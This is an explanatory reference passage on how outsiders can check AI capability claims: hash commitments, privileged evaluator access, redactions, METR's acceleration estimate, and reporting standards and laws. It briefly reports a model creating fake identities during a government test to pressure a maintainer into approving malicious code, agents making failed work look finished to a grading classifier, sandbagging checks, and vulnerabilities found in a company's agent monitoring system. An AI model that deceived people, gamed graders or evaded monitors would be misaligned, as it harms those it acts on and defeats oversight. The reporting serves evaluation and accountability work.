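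*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article in *The New York Times*, reported Anthropic's answer that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If this is accurate, it rules out the two most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents.

It doesn't rule out Mestre's preferred explanation. Anthropic's biologists could have steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes without seeing a Copenhagen transcript. Two groups searching large collections of DNA could also find the same system independently, and scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of copying. The claim that Claude led the discovery depends on records that Anthropic holds.

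The most useful of those records would be the full list of candidates, because 950 agents working for 21 hours (almost 20,000 agent-hours) could return a great many. If a biologist recognised the interesting one among hundreds, the biologist made an important part of the discovery. Anthropic's account would be much stronger if the agents ranked this system first and explained why.

### Proving possession before publication

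The Copenhagen team could have protected its claim to priority without revealing its work. Scientists have done this for centuries. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of letters in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed the Latin sentence they came from. Today, a researcher can publish a hash of the result, the same kind of short fingerprint that developers can use to identify a model's weights.

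The finder writes a document describing the result, adds a long random string, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Later the finder releases the document and the string. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and a match shows that the finder had that exact document when the hash was published. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the content and checking their guesses against the hash. Without it, if the document contained only the name of a faulty program, an attacker could hash the names of 10,000 programs and see which one matched.

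A hash commitment proves possession of a document, but the document may be wrong. Someone could commit to all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, reveal the correct one afterwards and appear to have predicted it. To prevent this, the finder has to publish the complete list of commitments and account for any that remain unopened. An independent archive should also record the date, since a company can edit its own web page. A hash can't establish who found the result, or whether a model found it without help.

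For some results, a finder can prove that they have the correct answer without revealing it. Someone who has factored an RSA number can use the factors to sign a message, and anyone can verify the signature with the number itself. A valid signature shows that the finder has broken that key. If the finder published only a hash of the factors, nobody could check that the factors were correct until the finder revealed them.

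Anthropic used hash commitments in April 2026, when it described software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. Anthropic therefore published hashes of selected reports on flaws and of programs that exploited them, using the standard hash function SHA-3. The company promised to replace each hash with the underlying document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

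At first outsiders could confirm only the few flaws that maintainers had already patched, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that was 27 years old. For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, when the post appeared, the deadline was 20 August. A checker can count the hashes in an archived copy of the post and see how many now have a matching document. A hash that still has no matching document after its deadline counts as unconfirmed, although a slow repair might explain the delay.

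The commitments covered only a small part of Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic also reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This is useful evidence about the quality of the reports, but Anthropic hired the contractors, and the percentage applies to the remaining thousands only if the 198 were typical.

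Software maintainers provided better confirmation. Mozilla said later in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had little reason to spend its engineers' time on flaws that didn't exist. Firefox's code is also public, so outsiders can inspect the repairs. The fixes are strong evidence that the model could help find many real flaws. Outsiders could estimate its error rate only if Mozilla or Anthropic also published how many reports the engineers rejected.

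## Reading reports by evaluators with privileged access

Outsiders can check a factorisation or a formal proof themselves, but they have no comparable output to check when a company makes claims about its pace of research. The evidence is in unreleased models, internal records and the experience of staff. Readers who want more than the company's word have to rely on outsiders to whom the company has given access, and the company usually has some control over what they publish.

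### What selected outsiders receive

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with outside testers. For GPT-5, testers received early snapshots, some of OpenAI's own results, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers need a version without them to find out whether it *could* help. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, and checked it for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain testers' data, which helps keep their test questions private.

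Some outsiders review a company's method instead of running their own tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI gave reviewers records of its test runs and collected their recommendations over several weeks. It adopted some and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The reviewers could question how OpenAI had interpreted its results, but they had no results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

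Assessors who work inside a company can see much more than outsiders can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided for its autumn assessment. The list includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

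### The terms of access

OpenAI published excerpts from its testers' contracts in the same November 2025 post. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, everything those models produce, and the testers' own work product, and the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

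The definition of an unreleased model covers any snapshot that the public can't use on the day the tester wants to publish. If OpenAI tests one snapshot and releases another, as it did with o3, results for the first therefore stay confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agrees to release them. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will need to know what the model could do.

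OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. It offers all its testers payment, free use of its models or both, and says payment never depends on the results. A tester therefore doesn't lose its fee by reporting something unwelcome, but it may still worry about getting the next contract.

METR's terms with Anthropic are better for readers in one important way.

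| | OpenAI's published excerpts | METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company's control over the text | Approves the publication in writing | May redact any non-public information |
| Tester's right to disclose redactions | None in the excerpts | May state that Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended on it |
| Payment | Offered to all testers; some decline | None, but Anthropic supplied free tokens |

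Unless evaluators have that right to disclose redactions, readers can't tell whether a report is missing something important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November report on Anthropic opens with nearly the opposite statement.

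The excerpts are only illustrative, so some of OpenAI's testers may have negotiated better terms. METR also keeps secrets from most of its own staff. Its confidentiality policy (METR, 2026) has six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer colleagues to look for mistakes.

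### Two figures from inside the companies

Some figures about AI research can come only from a company's own records. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the 26% as one of three kinds of measurement that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies. The figure was below 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude overestimates by half how long its own tasks would have taken a person, but estimates the other tasks correctly, the true share is 19%.

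The total amount of work also changes when AI makes it cheaper. Claude led 260 of every 1,000 hours' worth of work. If 100 of those were extra experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, Claude led only 160 of the remaining 900 hours, or 18%. The extra experiments may be valuable, but Claude hasn't taken over any existing work by doing them.

OpenAI's 46% depends on which tasks researchers delegate, as the numerical example at the start of this reference showed, and on how accurately OpenAI recognises success. In September the company described using an AI classifier to do this. If the classifier recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures, a reported 46% means a true rate of 45%. With the same error rates, the 23% that OpenAI reported for March would mean a true rate of 16%, so the true improvement would be about 29 percentage points rather than 23.

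The error could also go the other way, because newer agents may be better at making failed work look finished. If the classifier passed 25% of failures in October instead of 10%, the true rate was 32%. Someone with access could check this by grading a random sample of sessions from both months by hand, without knowing the classifier's verdicts. Anthropic says it wants embedded evaluators to monitor measurements like its own, and this check would be a good first task for them.

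Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even that.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's public and internal models over time and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny summarises the results:

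| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The range in the second row, 1.1 to 2.9, matters more than the confidence interval in the first. The interval covers random scatter around one chosen line, while the range shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum scores on many of the benchmarks behind AECI, which makes further progress harder to measure.

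METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs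 of life".

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The public data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because a factor of 2 is well inside METR's interval.

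### What the redactions leave unsupported

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR lists the missing material in a table, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since a rival would like to know which methods are working.

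The redactions make some of METR's findings harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI chart and argue about the slope. They have much less basis for judging the 80% figure because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued acceleration mostly to AI. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing too. Readers have to take these two findings largely on trust, even though they matter most for predicting what happens next.

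dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's report who favours an explanation other than AI, but the public version redacts that explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. These comments show that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause, but they don't refute METR's judgement, which also rests on internal data.

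Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR had already taken the unpublished evidence into account when it chose "about twice" and "perhaps 80%". Readers who adjust those figures because of that evidence would be counting it twice.

### Testing the conclusion for plausibility

Outsiders can still ask what else would have to be true if METR is right. Cotra does this by separating progress into two parts, better methods and more computation for training. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, improvement in methods has to speed up by more than overall progress does. For example, if each part used to provide half of the progress, doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve three times as fast.

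Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula from economics, with equal weights:

progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

If computation for experiments doesn't grow faster than before, tripling progress in methods takes nine times (3²) as much research labour. The next table applies this to METR's range, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration in each row.

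| Overall pace | Part of the pace due to AI | Required speed-up in methods | Required increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

Cotra estimates that a doubling would require people to be four to nine times as productive at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that their internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Cotra thinks the figures agree surprisingly well, but self-reports are weak evidence. Respondents to METR's survey reported far smaller gains, though Anthropic's staff do have better models than most of the public.

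Anthropic's 26% figure for the share of work Claude led is a reason to take the lower half of METR's range seriously. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, the staff produced the other 74% more than seven times as fast as they could have without AI. That isn't impossible, and both the labour model and the 26% are rough, but it would be an extraordinary speedup for work that people still lead.

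### Other readings of the same chart

Readers reached different conclusions by drawing new lines through METR's points. One chart by dprkay combines a jump with a slope 1.63 times as steep, and starts the new slope as soon as the larger Mythos models appear. But researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train the next one with its help. When dprkay started the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it was 1.69 times as steep instead of 1.63.

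A line through only the recent scores of Anthropic's smaller Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. The two trends can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus is partly catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, in which case its slope is a poor guide to the long-term pace. dprkay's best guess after trying all these lines was that progress is now about twice as fast as it used to be, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

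The internal models affect the answer a lot. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could claim that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. In his view, adding the internal models rules this out. Adding them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Outsiders can't test those internal models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to them either, so it depended heavily on scores that Anthropic supplied. The data points may not all be independent measurements. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same base models.

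nostalgebraist accepts the acceleration but doubts the explanation. When reasoning models sped up OpenAI's capability scores in 2024, nobody credited AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up about a year later shouldn't simply be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving late.

This explanation fits two of METR's findings. A late gain at one company would produce a smaller acceleration across all developers, and METR's estimate for all developers was 1.4 times. Such a gain would also be one of the non-AI factors that METR suspected in late 2025. The explanation is less convincing for the rest of 2026, since METR had seen internal evidence about why progress remained fast. Anyone can test it as Anthropic releases new models. Anthropic's slope should stay near its present level if nostalgebraist is right, but get steeper if AI assistance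 is driving progress and AI keeps improving.

### What access can catch

Privileged access is most useful when it lets evaluators find differences between the evidence and the published account. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In a review published in May, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative.

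A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 20 staff members are asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 19 say no and one doesn't reply. If the missing answer is counted as a no, the upper limit on the share of such staff who would say yes is 14%, with 95% confidence. If it is counted as a yes, the limit is 22%.

METR had three larger objections than the miscount: the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR called the report's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

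Readers who see only "METR agrees" miss most of this. They should also check which version of a review they are reading. METR published both an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report, and it recommends the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also states that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the report. METR had reviewed this kind of decision in its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, for which it compared the redacted and unredacted drafts.

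METR also had access to the private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the most important doubt: whether the speedup already exceeded two, the company's threshold.

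METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have made that correction with much confidence.

Access also lets outsiders attack a company's defences. During a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

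### Government testers

Two government bodies also test frontier models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both have worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers, which can give them access to early snapshots and versions without safeguards. They can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that private testers lack.

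AISI publishes research and some evaluations of named models, while companies summarise other results in their system cards. CAISI publishes less about American models. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but its few full public reports mostly cover Chinese models that anyone can download. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that "the government tested our model" unless the tester has published its findings.

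An AISI result from April 2026 shows how useful publication can be. Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models, and had given it only to selected partners. AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The result confirmed Anthropic's central claim in a test that Anthropic hadn't designed. AISI also qualified the claim. Its simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Ten attempts also give only a rough success rate, with a 95% interval from 11% to 60%.

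Government tests can cause problems of their own. Anthropic reported that during another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI was investigating its own test, so an outside review would be more convincing.

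### Questions to ask of any report

*Who chose the scope?* A company can avoid an unwelcome finding by leaving a topic out of the assessment, without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between safety and improving capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. How a company allocates computation is one of the three things Anthropic itself says the public should be able to follow. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the report neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's figures on the subject.

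Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and tokens. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers can meet the financial criterion more easily than the operational one.

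Evaluators' personal ties to AI companies also matter. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the legal standard of independence for accountants.

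The length of an evaluation and the size of its team limit how much it can check. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. That is a little over six months of work by one person to examine research that a whole company is doing. Fifteen interviews are enough to hear the main explanations, but not to estimate how common each view is among the staff. An evaluator with so little time has to choose a few questions and accept most of the company's data as accurate. METR warned after its 2025 pilot review that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

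Funding limits what evaluators can do even when access is free. An organisation that refuses payment from AI companies has to fund every assessment through donations, while competing with those companies for the same experts. One that accepts payment can afford more staff, but readers have more reason to worry that the hope of another contract influenced its findings.

A useful report states what kind of material the company withheld and which conclusions depend on it, as METR's table does. Readers can then discount those conclusions and keep the others. If a report doesn't mention redactions, readers should find out whether the evaluator had the right to mention them.

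*Could the evaluator have published a negative finding?* Under OpenAI's published terms, a tester needs written approval to publish any finding, good or bad. Anthropic could not remove METR's overall conclusions about risk, and METR has published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which is evidence against the view that METR only tells Anthropic what it wants to hear.

Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and a bank has no such power over its supervisors. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

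## Norms and laws on disclosure and independent checking

Companies decide how much to tell evaluators and the public unless a standard or law sets a minimum. Most existing rules cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computers. Far fewer rules apply to a developer's claim that its model is the best at mathematics than to a claim that it is safe.

### Reporting standards

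*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers the test's relevance to a particular threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, the model's score, the scores of people or other baselines, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies and 0.5 for each it partly satisfies. Compliance is voluntary. Most of the criteria apply equally well to claims about mathematics or coding.

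The best evidence on how well model reports meet the STREAM standard comes from before its release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. This can show what developers left out at the time, but not whether they have improved since. In Chaudhury's 2026 audit, readers could validate only 21% of claims, which suggests that large gaps remained.

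The same kind of checklist is also useful for the capability claims developers make in launch posts. The table applies six questions to OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The questions are adapted from STREAM and the eight parts of a complete claim.

| Question | What the post gives | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tested model the one customers get? | A general note on where the tests ran, and a warning that ChatGPT may answer differently | 0.5 |
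| How did the tester elicit the score? | The best result from any effort setting | 0.5 |
| How many tasks were there? | For FrontierMath Tier 4, a percentage that matches 40 of 41 problems | 0.5 |
| Who or what graded the answers? | For HealthBench Professional, the grading model and the treatment of refusals | 1 |
| Did the compared models work under the same conditions? | For ARC-AGI-3, scores from two different harnesses side by side | 0 |
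| Who ran the test? | For FrontierMath, no answer | 0 |

The post scores 2.5 out of 6, though another reader might grade it slightly differently. OpenAI could have gained two more points without revealing anything useful to competitors by adding two sentences, one saying who ran the FrontierMath test and one explaining the difference in harnesses.

NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted voluntary guidance that directly covers capability claims. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, invited comments on the draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft guides testers through choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

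Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that the draft should give more weight to reliability. Suppose two models score 80% on 100 tasks. One solves the same 80 tasks every time, while the other solves each task on 80% of its tries. A customer can learn which jobs to give the first model, but has to check everything the second one does. Readers could see this difference only if developers reported results from repeated runs.

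A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, deals with random error. It recommends adding generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model, to the usual methods. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Outsiders can use it only if they have the results for each question, which developers rarely publish.

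Shared file formats could make results easier to check. Every Eval Ever, a project of the research group EvalEval Coalition, defines a common format for results from different harnesses. A file can record the model, the settings, who ran the test and the answer to each question. With such files from two developers, a checker could make a paired comparison without paying to run either model. Using the format is voluntary, and a file can contain false numbers as easily as a chart can, but an empty field makes missing information much easier to notice.

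### Standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations that includes METR, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access, and how openly it reports its work. Because these conditions concern the relationship between evaluator and company, they are as relevant to capability claims as to safety claims. They apply only where the parties adopt them. Readers can check whether the evaluators state that an evaluation met AEF-1, and whether they list any exceptions.

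An international network of government AI institutes also published a guide to good practice for outside evaluators in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results, and it leaves out tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to more specialised guidance from METR, NIST and others. Evaluators usually need that extra guidance because many important claims in 2026, including OpenAI's 46%, are about agents.

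In a report on safety claims, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, says third-party assessments can confirm a company's findings, add an independent method, or supply expertise the company lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that describe how much an audit can establish. The table outlines each level and applies it to OpenAI's claim that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks.

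| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude about the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system, for a limited time, and some non-public information | The figure follows from the records OpenAI supplied |
| 2 | Much more internal material, with less reliance on the company's statements | A sample of sessions, chosen by the auditor, supports the figure |
| 3 | Broad and continuing access across the company | OpenAI is unlikely to have left out sessions that would change the figure |
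| 4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | OpenAI did not materially deceive the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, so he has an interest in seeing more of them. The levels are still useful to sceptics because they prevent a company from calling both a short visit and a thorough investigation an "audit".

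Most outside assessments fall below even level 1 because they rely on public products and information. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* adds that developers measure risks differently, so the results of two audits may not be comparable.

### What laws and public commitments require

The EU, California and the White House have each set out what frontier developers should disclose or let others check.

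| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that signed; others must meet the AI Act's duties in another way | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, by promise |
| Who receives the information | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public; a state office also receives assessments of internal use | A committee of the company's board |
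| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | None |

The EU code, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them.

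The safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on how it tested the model, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people and earlier models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 10% of a test's transcripts contained a serious fault, five samples would include a faulty one only 41% of the time, so the AI Office would often need to ask for more.

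Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model. A company can skip this if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice, so a company that offers a public interface and one that shares its internal records could both argue that they had complied.

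The public has little evidence of whether companies follow the code because the full reports go to the AI Office. Companies publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove commercial secrets. The Act also requires developers of these models to document their evaluation methods and results for the AI Office. This could let the office check some capability claims that the public can't.

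California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework explaining how they manage it. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that they use internally and outsiders can't test.

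The law bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. This could cover a false claim that a model can't help with a major cyberattack, but not an inflated mathematics score. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to secure a similar right to disclose redactions in its agreement with Anthropic.

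An early dispute showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the law, so the group couldn't ask a court to decide what the framework meant.

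The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less detailed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives from the six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

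In the text quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Under this wording, an auditor could confirm that a company ran every planned test without checking whether the scores were right. None of the four layers specifies how to measure capability or requires the auditor to publish its findings.

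The accord may become stricter. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of future laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. For now, Trump calls the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Anthropic's own plan goes further than the accord. The company wants evaluators from several organisations to have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to report incidents.

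Exaggerated capability claims fall mainly under older laws against deceiving customers and investors. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that testing had shown 53% accuracy on general text. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The case shows that a regulator can act on a false benchmark-style number, but the commission acted after the company had sold the product and didn't make other developers publish their tests.

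### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have real reasons to keep some of their evidence private, though few of those reasons apply to all of it.

Competitors can learn from a developer's figures. They can infer from a sudden fall in loss that some new method or larger training run has worked, even if they don't know which. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki accepted this disadvantage because he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI's, so disclosure by one company can encourage others to follow, which reduces the disadvantage of going first.

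Delaying publication also makes a figure less useful to competitors. At the rate METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.08 in six months, roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and the model that began producing major mathematical results. A competitor that saw the curve six months late would know only where OpenAI had been six months earlier. The delay wouldn't hurt historians of AI progress, but it would hurt customers and governments, who often have to decide about a model in its first weeks. Delayed publication therefore works best when a regulator gets the current figures.

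The US government has set up a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. According to EY, an executive order formalised it in June 2026, after CAISI had signed agreements with several developers in May. A regulator can compare confidential reports from several companies, which no single company can do. But the public still has to trust the regulator, and learns little if the regulator never publishes its conclusions.

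Misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy when a test involves weapons or hacking, because a full transcript of a successful attack could serve as instructions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain what a test was for and what kind of user it was meant to represent. UK AISI summarises the proposal as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful ways around safeguards. A developer can follow this advice and still publish the number of tasks and attempts, the pass mark and the standard error, none of which would help an attacker.

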